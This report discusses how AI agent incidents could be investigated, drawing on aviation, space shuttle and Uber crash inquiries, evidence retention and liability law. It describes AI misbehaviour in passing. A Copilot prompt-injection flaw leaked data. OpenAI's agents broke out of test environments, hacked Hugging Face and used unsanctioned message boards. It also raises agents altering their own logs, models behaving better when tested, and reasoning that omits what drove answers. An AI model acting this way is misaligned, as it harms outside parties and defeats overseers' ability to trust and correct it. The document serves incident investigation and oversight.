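- Activity logs record everything that went into and came out of the agent. This includes the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the web page, the model's written reasoning, and the actions it took. The logs should also cover the *scaffolding*, the code that connects the model to its tools.
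- System documentation and access covers the exact version and settings of the model, how the developer trained it, and what changed recently. In a serious case, it also includes access to the model itself so that investigators can try to reproduce the failure.
- Information about tools covers what the agent could do with each tool, how it got permission, what errors occurred, and the state of the tool before and after, such as the contents of a shopping cart.

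Ezell and colleagues apply the scheme to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email. Researchers found that a malicious email could make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user clicking anything, and Microsoft fixed the flaw. Outsiders cannot tell from the public information whether the model failed to recognise the email's instructions as hostile or recognised them and followed them anyway. Because these failures might need different repairs, an investigator would want to distinguish them, using the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's written reasoning and the records of Microsoft's defences before and after the fix. The written reasoning would be useful but not conclusive, because it does not always match how a model reached its answer.

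The framework is a good starting point, but an investigator of a frontier developer would also want evidence about how the model came to behave as it did and what the company knew. The table adds four such items below the original three groups. The rules in the last column are proposals, not existing law. The 30-day figure and the agreements not to store some customers' data come from developers' published policies. The other descriptions of how evidence disappears are informed guesses.

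| Evidence | Who holds it | How it may vanish | Rule that would keep it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activity logs | The developer and any company that built a product on the model | Routine deletion, for example after 30 days; some customers' data is never stored | A minimum period, and an automatic halt to deletion after an incident |
| System documentation and access | The developer and the product's builder | An update can replace settings and code within hours | A dated copy of every configuration in use |
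| Tool information | The tool's owner, the user and the developer | A web page or shopping cart can change within minutes | A snapshot whenever the agent spends money, sends data or changes an account |
| Model weights at the time of the event | The developer, sometimes also its cloud provider | The developer may delete old or experimental versions | Keep every version that had access to outside systems |
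| Training data and environments | The developer, its data suppliers and contractors | Staff may clear storage or a contract may end within months | Keep a list of the data, and copies of the environments and scoring code |
| Monitoring alerts | The developer, the cloud provider and the product's builder | Routine deletion within weeks; staff may dismiss an alert without giving a reason | Keep all alerts, including dismissed ones, with the decision and who made it |
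| Staff messages | The employer, and staff on their own phones | Automatic deletion within days or months | Halt deletion for everyone involved as soon as an incident occurs |

Of all the evidence, a model's weights probably cost the least to keep relative to their value. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard disk. Without the version involved in the failure, investigators can only test a successor, which the developer may already have trained not to make the same mistake.

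Training environments are the simulated tasks in which a model practises and the developer scores the results. They matter because a badly designed score can reward the behaviour that later causes an accident. Keeping all the training data would be much more expensive than keeping the weights, and some of it may belong to other people, so a detailed list of the data, with the means to retrieve each part, might have to be enough.

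Alerts and staff messages show what people at the company knew before the accident. The Kemeny Commission could trace the lost warning before Three Mile Island because the engineer's memo had survived. Today, a similar warning might be a message in a chat channel that automatically deletes messages after a month, or an alert that an employee dismissed.

A company should keep users' complaints as well as automatic alerts, because the alerts will not cover everything. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of failures in cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Sidhu and colleagues also reviewed the published safety policies of 11 developers. Only about half described a dedicated framework for responding to incidents and investigating them, though the others may have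 unpublished ones.

A duty to halt deletion needs a clear starting point. An aviation accident is usually obvious, but an AI developer might argue for weeks about whether its agent's odd behaviour counts as an incident, while the logs expire. The duty should therefore start when an employee or outsider makes a credible report, before anyone has established what happened. The current American bills also need to define when such a duty begins.

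### Privacy, secrets and logs that an agent could change

The most serious objection to long retention is privacy. People ask AI systems about their illnesses and marriages, and companies give agents their contracts and source code. Keeping all of these records for years would create a tempting target for thieves and for governments that want to use them for other purposes. Removing names offers limited protection. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymized data.

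Ezell and colleagues recommend storing complete logs for a limited period and keeping them longer if an investigation becomes necessary. They reported that Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. They suggest longer periods for riskier uses, such as agents that handle financial decisions or can access people's accounts. Logs of ordinary conversations could then expire quickly. Incident reports would contain edited extracts, and only investigators would see the full logs.

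Thirty days may still be too short. As with the two-hour cockpit recordings, the evidence could be gone before anyone knows to save it, because an intruder who steals data quietly may go unnoticed for months. The EU's AI Act will require companies to keep the automatic logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, which seems a more realistic minimum for agents that can act on other people's computers.

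Some customers have agreements under which the developer does not store their data. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may then be impossible and suggest restricting who qualifies for these agreements. Another option is to require these customers to keep their own logs, at least when they use agents. An investigator could then request the logs from the customer, and the developer would still not see them.

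Developers will also object that weights, training methods and internal instructions are trade secrets. The NTSB's rules separate access from publication. A manufacturer cannot withhold a design because it is secret, but it can mark the pages it considers confidential. The board may publish those pages when it needs them to support a key finding, a recommendation or the probable cause, but it must give the manufacturer at least ten days' notice. American law protects cockpit voice recordings further by restricting their use in court. An AI investigator could adopt the same separation and make the final decision about what to publish. At present, outsiders depend on what a developer agrees to show them, as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, did when it examined the conduct of OpenAI's agents in 2026.

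Developers have a stronger case when the evidence would help an attacker. A copy of the weights on a government server gives thieves a second place to steal them from. Ezell and colleagues suggest that investigators examine models on the developer's premises or through a special connection with technical support. The investigator should still choose the tests, as the NTSB does, and should hold a *fingerprint* of the weights, a short number computed from the file, which changes if anyone alters the file. Reports can leave out the details of a security flaw until the affected companies have repaired it. Given the Bayer case, though, the company under investigation should not decide what to leave out.

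In the case of the travel agent, no single company holds all the evidence. The developer may have the model's reasoning, the travel company has the customer's request and the scaffolding, and the cloud provider knows where the data went. Whoever runs the website may have the hidden text. An investigator would need to send all of them a preservation notice on the first day, and would need powers that extend to suppliers, as the NTSB's have since 2024. Matching the records requires shared identifiers and accurate clocks, which is why Ezell and colleagues recommend storing timestamps and session identifiers with every log. Companies would have to agree on the format before an accident, because nobody can add a missing identifier later.

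The last difficulty is that an AI agent may be able to alter the logs of its own actions, which an aircraft cannot do to its flight recorder. Agents often have permission to create and change files. If an agent can also reach its logs, investigators cannot assume that they are complete, since entries could have disappeared through a software fault, a careless attempt to free disk space or deliberate deletion. Developers should therefore have separate software write the logs to storage that the agent cannot change. They could also regularly send digital fingerprints of the logs to an outside body, so that later changes could be detected. The logging software may still miss some actions, so investigators should check the logs against records that other companies made independently.

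## Establishing the cause, including when the cause lies in a trained model

Once investigators have the recordings and documents, they build a timeline. They align the timestamps from different sources, mark the moments when someone could have acted differently, and ask whether doing so would have prevented the accident. They usually find many events and conditions without which the accident would not have happened, some dating from years earlier. So they have to decide which ones to call causes and how far back to go.

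### One probable cause or many

American law requires the NTSB to determine a probable cause, a short statement that names the main failure and usually some contributing factors. In August 2006, for example, the crew of Comair flight 5191 took off in the dark from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky. The runway was too short for their aircraft, and 49 of the 50 people on board died. The board found that the probable cause was that the crew did not use the available cues to work out where they were and did not check that they were on the right runway.

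A statement like this makes the board commit itself, and a busy reader can remember it. But it does not explain why two trained pilots missed the cues. Some boards, including Australia's, list contributing factors without singling out a probable cause.

In 1997 the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen proposed a chart called an AcciMap, which shows how different people and organizations contributed to an accident. The investigator divides a page into levels, usually six, with the government at the top, then regulators, company management, operational managers, the actions and physical events of the day, and finally the equipment and surroundings. The investigator puts the accident and the events that led directly to it near the bottom, asks which decisions or conditions made each event possible, places those on the level where they arose, and draws arrows to what they influenced. The chart can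 show, for instance, that two offices each weakened their own safeguard because they relied on the other's.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed another method, CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory). Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), accepted that a chain of events explains the failure of a physical part well. She wanted a model that also covered social and organisational causes, so she treated accidents as failures of control. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* applies the method to the Comair crash, using an analysis by a Comair pilot, Paul Nelson. In outline, it works like this:

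1. Name the hazard and the constraint that should have prevented it. At Lexington the hazard was aircraft using the wrong runway.
2. Describe the physical events. No part of the aircraft had failed.
3. Draw the control structure, meaning everyone who should have enforced the constraint and the instructions and feedback that passed between them. This included the crew, the airline, the control tower, the airport, the company that drew the charts, and several FAA offices.
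4. For each of them, record their safety responsibilities, what they did that was unsafe, what they wrongly believed, and the circumstances that made their actions seem sensible.
5. Look for weaknesses in the structure as a whole, such as missing feedback, and recommend changes.

Step 4 guards against hindsight because the investigator starts by assuming that people acted reasonably given what they knew. At Lexington, construction work had changed the route to the runway, but the crew's chart still showed the old one. The airport had faxed a notice to Comair, which did not include it in the crew's paperwork. A single tired controller was doing two jobs after managers had ignored requests for more staff. The airport had passed its last three FAA inspections and believed that following the rules was enough. This account identifies many more things to fix than the probable cause does, but it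 does not rank them for an organisation that can fix only a few.

An investigation's method affects which causes it finds. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009), in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, examined eight investigation manuals. All eight assumed that several lines of cause and effect combine to produce an accident, and they generally directed investigators to examine people, technology, organisation and information. The paper concluded that the causes an investigation finds reflect the assumptions of its accident model, and that each cause then tends to become a separate problem to fix. The study covered only manuals, and experienced investigators may depart from theirs. But Leveson also warned that a model can filter the evidence an investigator collects. According to IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, investigators seldom recognise the model they are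 using, which makes it hard for readers to allow for its bias.

### Columbia and Challenger

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam came off the fuel tank of the space shuttle *Columbia* 82 seconds after launch and hit the left wing. During re-entry sixteen days later, hot gas entered the wing through the damage and destroyed the shuttle, killing all seven astronauts. Some NASA engineers doubted that anything so light could break the hard edge of the wing. To test this, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board had a gas gun fire a block of foam at a wing panel at more than 500 miles an hour. The foam made a hole about 16 inches across, which left little doubt about the physical cause.

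To support its finding that NASA's culture was as much to blame as the foam, the board compared the accident with the loss of *Challenger* in 1986, when hot gas leaked past a rubber seal in a booster rocket. Before *Challenger*, seals had come back damaged from several flights, and each safe landing made managers more willing to accept the damage. The same had happened with foam strikes before *Columbia*. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who had studied *Challenger* and helped the board with its comparison, calls this the normalisation of deviance.

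Managers also treated doubts similarly in the two cases. On the night before *Challenger*'s launch, managers in effect asked engineers to prove that a launch in cold weather would be unsafe. During *Columbia*'s flight, engineers wanted photographs of the wing, but managers did not pursue them because nobody had established a formal need. The board concluded that NASA had never fixed the institutional failings behind *Challenger*. It recommended that NASA work to stop the foam coming off and create an independent technical authority to control safety requirements and any exceptions to them.

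It is harder to show by testing that culture caused an accident than that foam did. An investigator who looks for a poor safety culture after a disaster will nearly always find some evidence of one, and the 87 shuttle flights between the *Challenger* and *Columbia* accidents returned safely under much the same management. Comparing the two accidents strengthens the board's case, because similar decisions preceded both even though different hardware failed. But nobody could test whether *Columbia* would have returned safely if NASA had been better run.

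### The Uber crash in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, a Volvo with an experimental self-driving system struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a street at night in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was testing the system, and an Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The table is based on the vehicle's data, as published in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

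| Seconds before impact | Classification of the woman | Predicted path | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None; the car is travelling at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
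| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | The system plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | The system detects an emergency and suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | An alert sounds and the system begins a plan to slow gradually |
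| 0.02 | | | The driver turns the wheel at 39 mph |

The sensors tracked the woman for more than five seconds, but the system never identified that she was crossing the road. Whenever her classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it could not use her past movement to predict her path. Its engineers had also not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its drivers to expect this.

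Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently. Uber relied on the driver to handle real emergencies, but the system did not alert her when the delay began. By the time the delay ended, the car could no longer stop in time within Uber's braking limit, which was about 70% of what the car could achieve on a good surface. In that situation, the system was designed not to brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

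The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking was switched off because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the car's brakes had no way to prioritize commands from two systems. When Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system on, the car missed the woman in 17 of 20 variations and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a British research centre also found in track tests that the system could prevent the collision or greatly reduce the car's speed.

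The driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data showed that she had not. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, which the NTSB thought was probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

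She had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving. People are poor at monitoring a machine that rarely fails, a problem psychologists call automation complacency. Until the previous autumn, a second employee had sat beside the driver. Uber removed that person after a new tablet made it easier to report the system's mistakes. Removing the second employee also let the company run more cars. Uber had cameras facing its drivers but rarely checked the video. It had no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also did that job.

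The board decided that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the system. It listed Uber's risk assessment, supervision of drivers and safety culture as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight. Yet it addressed one of its six recommendations to Uber, the other five to the federal road-safety regulator, Arizona and an association of state vehicle officials, and none to drivers.

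### How the stopping point changes the remedy

An investigator could stop at any of the following points and give a true explanation of the crash. The last column lists the changes that followed or, for Arizona, the change the board recommended.

| Stopping point | Explanation | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The pedestrian | She crossed away from a crosswalk, with methamphetamine in her blood | Tempe added signs and removed a brick path that seemed to lead to the road |
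| The driver | She was looking at her phone | Uber made its drivers sign a separate phone policy |
| The software | It discarded the woman's earlier positions and delayed braking | Uber kept the positions and removed the delay |
| The combined systems | Uber's system switched off Volvo's emergency braking | Uber changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's system on |
| Uber's management | It relied on one driver and rarely checked on her | Uber put two employees in each car, monitored drivers live and created a safety department |
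| The state | Arizona did not assess companies' safety plans before they tested | Require an application and have experts review it |

Rasmussen observed that investigators tend to stop when they reach a familiar cause with a known cure. At Tempe, the familiar cause would probably have been the driver. Replacing her would have left the next driver with the same dull task and the same software.

The software changes would probably have prevented this crash. In Uber's own simulation, the revised system braked more than four seconds before the point of impact. But those changes do little to prevent crashes caused by other kinds of failure. Better management protects against more kinds of failure, and better state oversight also covers other companies. The evidence for these broader changes is weaker, because investigators can simulate earlier braking but not a better safety department. A good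 report therefore recommends changes at several levels and states how strong the evidence is for each.

Investigators did not explain why the system classified the woman as a vehicle at one moment and a bicycle at another. The classification software had probably been trained on examples. The board treated such errors as normal in an experimental system and asked why Uber had so few safeguards against them.

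### What changes with a large trained model

Uber could delete the one-second delay because engineers had written it. When a large language model breaks out of a test environment, no single line of code causes it to do so. The behaviour comes from billions of weights acting together, each adjusted many times during training. Researchers can link some behaviours to patterns of activity inside a model, but they cannot read its weights the way an engineer reads a program.

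The same model may also behave differently the next time it runs. Developers usually let it choose its words partly at random, and in a long task a small early difference can lead an agent to take a completely different course. An investigator therefore has to measure how often a behaviour occurs. If an agent misbehaves in one run out of a thousand, the chance of missing this in 1,000 independent runs is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. About 3,000 runs reduce that chance to 5%.

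An investigator can ask the model why it acted as it did, but the answer is weak evidence. In an experiment that Anthropic published in 2025, researchers added hints to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may do better. An explanation given afterwards is even less reliable, because the model may produce a plausible story from the transcript it is shown. Investigators need to check a model's account against other evidence, as they did in Tempe, where they checked the driver's unreliable account against the tablet's data.

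Using other AI systems to read the evidence causes a similar problem. The investigators of the 2026 attack on Hugging Face had more than a thousand very long transcripts and needed AI tools to read them. Those tools often missed key details or gave wrong and overconfident answers, according to the investigators' post, archived by the newsletter The Code.

### The methods METR proposed

After that attack, METR proposed independent investigations of the most serious incidents involving AI agents, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes. METR wants investigators to establish whether the misbehaviour can be traced to particular runs of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. It also wants them to ask whether the behaviour appeared suddenly and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the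 causes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

**Rerunning the models.** Investigators put the same models into similar situations and change one thing at a time. They might forbid the agent to leave the test environment, or give it a task it can solve honestly. If the misbehaviour becomes much rarer, they have found a condition that contributes to it. This shows what triggers the behaviour, but not how the model acquired it. Each run may take days of expensive computing, and the investigators need a secure copy of the original environment, since the agent may attack something again. The model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

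**Searching the training data.** Investigators can give a language model written instructions to read the training records and flag behaviour similar to the incident. This can show how often the behaviour occurred, when it began, and whether the developer's scoring rewarded it. Rare behaviour is hard to count this way. If one training episode in 10,000 contains a break-out, and the model wrongly flags one in 100 of the other episodes, a million episodes would produce about 10,000 false alarms and contain only 100 real cases, so people would have to check many of the results. Even an accurate count would not prove that those episodes caused the incident. The search also requires access to data that developers guard closely.

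Interviewing staff is probably the cheapest method, and the best way to learn why they made their choices. Engineers can say why they designed a reward a particular way, whether they had seen the behaviour before, and why somebody dismissed a warning. But they may forget, protect colleagues or follow a lawyer's advice, so investigators need to compare their answers with messages and logs from the time.

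Investigators can test whether particular training episodes contributed to a behaviour by removing them, training the model again and comparing the results. Researchers call this an *ablation*. It is the closest equivalent to firing foam at the shuttle's wing, because it tests a suspected cause directly. If the behaviour disappears, the removed episodes probably contributed to it, provided that removing the same amount of other data does not have the same effect. If the behaviour remains, the removed episodes may still have contributed, because other episodes could have taught the model the same thing.

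Retraining is also by far the most expensive of the four methods. A complete training run for a frontier model can cost more than $100 million, and one comparison may not be enough, because training involves chance. Investigators could retrain a smaller model or repeat only the last stage of training, but then they would have to show that the result applies to the original. METR suggests ablations only for especially thorough investigations.

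The period investigators examine matters as much as their method. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that worked on the Hugging Face inquiry, reports that OpenAI's agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May 2026. Nearly all the inquiry's data came from one week in July, so investigators could not trace how this behavior had developed.

A developer may want to fix only the most visible behaviour. MIT OpenCourseWare compares this to a game of "whack a mole", in which an organisation treats symptoms and keeps having the same accident. For example, a developer might train a model not to attack one kind of website without removing its wider tendency to get around obstacles. Investigators should therefore test a proposed fix in situations the developer did not use when creating it.

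Investigators do not have to wait for a complete explanation of the model before making recommendations. According to The Decoder, at least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's discovery that its own models were responsible for the attack. CAST can help explain why the test environment had a route to the internet and why nobody noticed sooner. *CAST for AI Systems* (2025), a set of slides from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, derives seven kinds of loss and 14 hazards from 100 AI incidents. The common cause of the losses that arose mainly with mobile systems was a failure to keep a minimum distance, which fits Tempe well. An investigator of AI agents would need a similarly clear constraint, perhaps that no agent under test may reach an outside computer without permission.

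A finding about the model itself may have to remain provisional. Sidhu and colleagues describe a scheme that classifies each technical cause of an AI failure as "known" or "potential". An investigating board could do the same, listing an open network connection as a known cause and a suspect training run as a potential one until someone has tested it.

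## Keeping safety findings apart from blame and liability

An engineer has good reason to tell investigators as little as possible if she expects her answers to be used in a prosecution or a damages suit.

One reason to separate safety investigations from blame is that people who fear punishment withhold facts. Without those facts, investigators may miss a cause that could lead to another accident. So the law protects some of what people tell investigators, even if a guilty person occasionally benefits.

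Danish air traffic control offers some evidence that fear of punishment discourages people from reporting mistakes. Until 2001, controllers who admitted that they had let two aircraft come too close could be punished. A new law then made reporting compulsory but confidential, and exempted most honest mistakes from punishment. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the law's first year. Because the law introduced the duty and the protection together, it is unclear how much each contributed to the rise. The figures also don't measure whether the law prevented accidents.

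### How the law protects what people say

Most countries' air accident investigators work under Annex 13 of the 1944 Chicago Convention on International Civil Aviation. The annex makes preventing accidents the "sole objective" of an investigation and excludes apportioning blame or liability. Some American proposals for an AI board include similar clauses.

Annex 13 also restricts the use of certain records, including witness statements and cockpit recordings, because a statement of purpose does not stop a prosecutor from asking for the investigators' files. Under the test quoted by 2 Hare Court (2022), a London barristers' chambers, an exception requires a designated authority to decide that the benefit of disclosure outweighs the likely harm, at home and abroad, to the current investigation or any future one.

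American law keeps the NTSB's analysis and findings of probable cause, and the Chemical Safety Board's conclusions, out of damages suits, but lawyers may use the factual reports written by NTSB investigators. After the Alaska Airlines door plug came off, for example, a passenger's lawyer could use the investigators' evidence that bolts were missing, but would need another expert to tell a jury whose fault that was. The rule also stops the NTSB from deciding lawsuits indirectly, since many jurors would defer to it.

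The NTSB is not allowed to publish the audio from a cockpit voice recorder, so it publishes the relevant parts of a written transcript. A judge can release the recording for use in a lawsuit only after listening to it in private and deciding that a fair trial is impossible without it. Limits like these made it easier for pilots to accept a microphone that picks up everything they say at work, including private conversation.

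People who report their own near misses need another kind of protection, because investigators may never hear of these mistakes otherwise. In December 1974 TWA flight 514 descended too early on its way to Dulles airport and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

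The FAA set up a national reporting programme, but pilots hesitated to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976 NASA, which cannot punish pilots, has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System. A pilot who reports an inadvertent violation within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension, although the FAA may still record the violation. This protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate acts, and pilots the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years cannot claim it. NASA removes identifying details before it shares a report.

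England has tried something similar in hospitals. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which opened in October 2023, offers staff a "safe space". The body may not pass on what they say in interviews except in limited circumstances, such as a continuing danger to patients or an order from the High Court. In July 2025 Penny Dash's review for the government recommended moving the body into the Care Quality Commission, the regulator that inspects hospitals and can prosecute them, and the government adopted the proposal. Parliament could preserve the safe space after such a move, but a nurse would then be confiding in an organisation whose other staff might prosecute her employer.

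### A coroner's demand for a cockpit recording

On March 13, 2014, a helicopter crashed in Norfolk, England, killing the four men on board. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) published its report in October 2015. Before the inquests in January 2016, the county's senior coroner ordered the AAIB and its chief inspector to give her the cockpit recording or a full transcript. When they did not, she imposed a £100 fine. The government challenged her in the High Court, and the pilots' union joined the case.

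In September 2016 the judges set aside the order and the fine. They held that a coroner's general power to demand documents did not override the recording's protection under the Chicago treaty. Only the High Court could lift that protection, after applying the Annex 13 test. The judges also thought the coroner had little to gain from the recording, because the AAIB had more expertise than anyone else in finding the causes of air crashes. They saw "no public interest in having unnecessary duplication of investigations or inquiries" (UK Inquest Law Blog, *There is no public interest in having unnecessary duplication of Investigations*). A coroner should normally accept the AAIB's findings unless there is credible evidence that its investigation was incomplete or flawed.

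The same judges ruled that day on a request from Sussex Police. A vintage jet had crashed onto a road during the Shoreham Airshow in August 2015, killing 11 people, and detectives wanted the cockpit film, the pilot's statements to the AAIB and the AAIB's test results. Hill Dickinson's *Shoreham* reports that the court gave the police the film but not everything they had asked for. The pilot had chosen to switch the camera on, and it would have recorded the same pictures whatever the disclosure rules were. Handing over his statements, however, would have discouraged future pilots from speaking frankly.

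That reasoning separates evidence that exists anyway from evidence that people provide only because they trust the protection. It can still produce strange results. The prosecution showed the Shoreham film in open court at the pilot's criminal trial, and the jury acquitted him in 2019. The High Court still refused to release the film to the coroner in 2022. UK Inquest Law Blog's *A coroner may not use protected material from an aircrash investigation* describes how strong the ruling makes the protection. The inquest reached a conclusion of unlawful killing in December 2022 without the film.

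A Scottish judge, Lord Jones, had struck the balance differently after a helicopter crash near Sumburgh in Shetland killed four people in 2013. He ordered the AAIB to give the recorder to prosecutors, who wanted experts to assess the crew's flying. Aerossurance's *Scottish Court Orders Release of Sumburgh Helicopter CVFDR* quotes his view that the prosecutor's investigation of the deaths was in the interests of justice. He added that his order would not set a precedent. Deciding case by case lets a judge respond to an unusually serious death, but it prevents anyone from promising pilots that a recording will stay private.

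### Families, companies and the duty of candour

A report that lists a dozen contributing factors and blames nobody can look like another evasion to a bereaved family. They may reasonably want to know who ignored the warning, and to see that person lose their job or stand trial. Punishment can also make people safer by deterring recklessness and removing reckless people from dangerous work.

The protection was designed for frightened pilots and nurses, but a large company can also benefit from it. A company has lawyers and a share price to defend, and if its dealings with investigators were secret, it could use that secrecy to keep embarrassing facts out of court. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) praises aviation's willingness to learn from mistakes but notes that Boeing's culture still produced irresponsible decisions. Much of what the public knows about those decisions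 came from subpoenas and whistleblowers.

Aviation's no-blame rules also developed alongside institutions that hold people and companies responsible. The FAA can suspend a pilot's licence, prosecutors can charge a manufacturer, and an airline usually has to compensate passengers on international flights up to a fixed limit, whether or not it was at fault. The NTSB can leave liability alone because other bodies deal with it. A country that copied only the investigator and its protections would have the secrecy but lack the accountability those other bodies provide.

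The Hillsborough disaster shows how much an institution may hide to protect its reputation. On April 15, 1989, a crush at a football stadium in Sheffield killed 97 Liverpool supporters, and the police blamed the crowd. In 2012 an independent panel found that the police had covered up their own failures. The police and their lawyers had substantially amended 164 statements and removed criticism of the police from 116 of them. A trial over the changes collapsed in 2021 because the judge ruled that the statements were meant for a type of public inquiry that was not a court, so changing them could not pervert the course of justice.

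The families campaigned for a legal duty of candour, which would require officials to tell inquiries the truth even when it damages them. The government introduced the Public Office (Accountability) Bill in September 2025. According to the Law Gazette, it stalled in January 2026 because campaigners objected to exempting the intelligence services. The government gave way, and the House of Commons passed the bill unanimously on July 14 (Lawless, 2026, *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*). According to Mondaq's *The Hillsborough Law Bill*, it is at second reading in the House of Lords, with several stages left before it could become law.

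Officials who intentionally or recklessly broke the duty could go to prison for up to two years, according to Full Fact (2026). The bill would also cover some private companies, including those that provide services under a direct contract with a public authority. Mondaq quotes the government's example of a software supplier in a scandal like the Post Office's. By the same reasoning, a company that sold a public authority a faulty AI system might have to volunteer what it knew.

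A safe space removes a reason for silence, and a duty of candour punishes silence. The law can combine them by requiring an organisation to disclose what it knows and barring prosecutors from using an employee's answers against that employee. European aviation already combines compulsory reporting with protection for the people who report. Under Regulation 376/2014, authorities remove names from reports and apply a "just culture", tolerating honest mistakes but not gross negligence or deliberate violations. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) cites this as proof that a duty to report is compatible with non-punitive treatment of the reporter.

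### Reporting AI incidents to the enforcer

By contrast, Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authorities that also enforce the Act. In draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) says one purpose of reporting is to make providers take responsibility for their products. Providers therefore report incidents to the body that may punish them, much as American pilots did before NASA took over their reports.

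According to Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), Michael Chatzipanagiotis proposes that the EU separate incident reporting from liability and create independent authorities to investigate incidents, as aviation does. His proposal appears in *Incident reporting and investigation under the AI Act*, a 2026 article in the International Journal of Law and Information Technology. Ansari adds that the companies operating a technology, its regulators and its investigators should be separate institutions, because otherwise companies tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

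The proposal works better for employees than for companies. NASA can keep one pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and a description of an unusual failure would often reveal which one it was. *Beyond Predictable Paths* suggests replacing free text with categories broad enough that each contains many reports. That would protect the person reporting, but an investigator could learn little about a new kind of failure from its category alone. A board could publish the categories and keep the full account for its own investigators.

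A frontier developer also needs immunity less than a pilot does. Its engineers may fear for their careers, but the company can afford to pay for the harm it causes. Protecting engineers who report near misses, while leaving the company liable for damage, would keep most of the benefit of Chatzipanagiotis's idea and lose less accountability.

### A computer crime without a person who intended it

Separating safety from liability makes sense only if somebody can be held liable, and this is uncertain when an AI agent breaks into another company's computers. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to *intentionally* access a computer without authorisation and obtain information. Even its provision on reckless damage requires intentional access. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without direct human instruction, and Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish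 (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, ask what the intent requirement means when the intruder is an AI agent.

Alston & Bird (2026), a law firm, points out that a person who knowingly did the same thing would be committing a crime. But to convict a company, prosecutors normally have to show that particular employees had criminal intent, as Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the looming problem of criminal scienter* explains, and an AI agent has no intent in the usual legal sense. Prosecutors might argue that staff who knew their agents kept breaking out, and ran them again, intended the result. The case would then depend on what those employees knew, which is also what a safety investigator would most want them to disclose.

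British law has much the same difficulty. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) quotes the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which requires an "intent to secure access" to a program or data. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* asks whether Parliament should make it an offence to release a dangerous system negligently or recklessly.

Victims can sue under the American hacking law too, but they also have to show that someone violated it. A negligence claim looks more promising, because it requires only a failure to take reasonable care. California has made such claims somewhat easier. Under its Assembly Bill 316, developers who are sued can't escape liability just by arguing that the AI acted autonomously (Scarcella and Merken, 2026, *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*).

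Members of Congress disagree about whether this is enough. At a House Oversight Committee hearing on December 2, 2026, Representative Eric Burlison, a Republican, wanted to establish where existing laws, such as the hacking law and the laws against fraud and theft, fell short before writing new ones. He also warned that a regulation can take two or three years to develop and be out of date by the time it takes effect. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, argued that the hacks came from human decisions, because people had designed the test environments, issued the credentials and supervised the runs. Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Congress to make companies test their most powerful models, report serious incidents and give independent evaluators access. Johnson (2026) describes the exchange in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*.

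Chilson's point is a good argument for negligence suits, but it does not establish the intent that a hacking prosecution must prove. The hacking law also does not require a company to report an incident or preserve the evidence, and Plummer's side could fairly call that the larger gap. Burlison's worry about delay applies less to duties like reporting and preserving evidence than to detailed technical rules.

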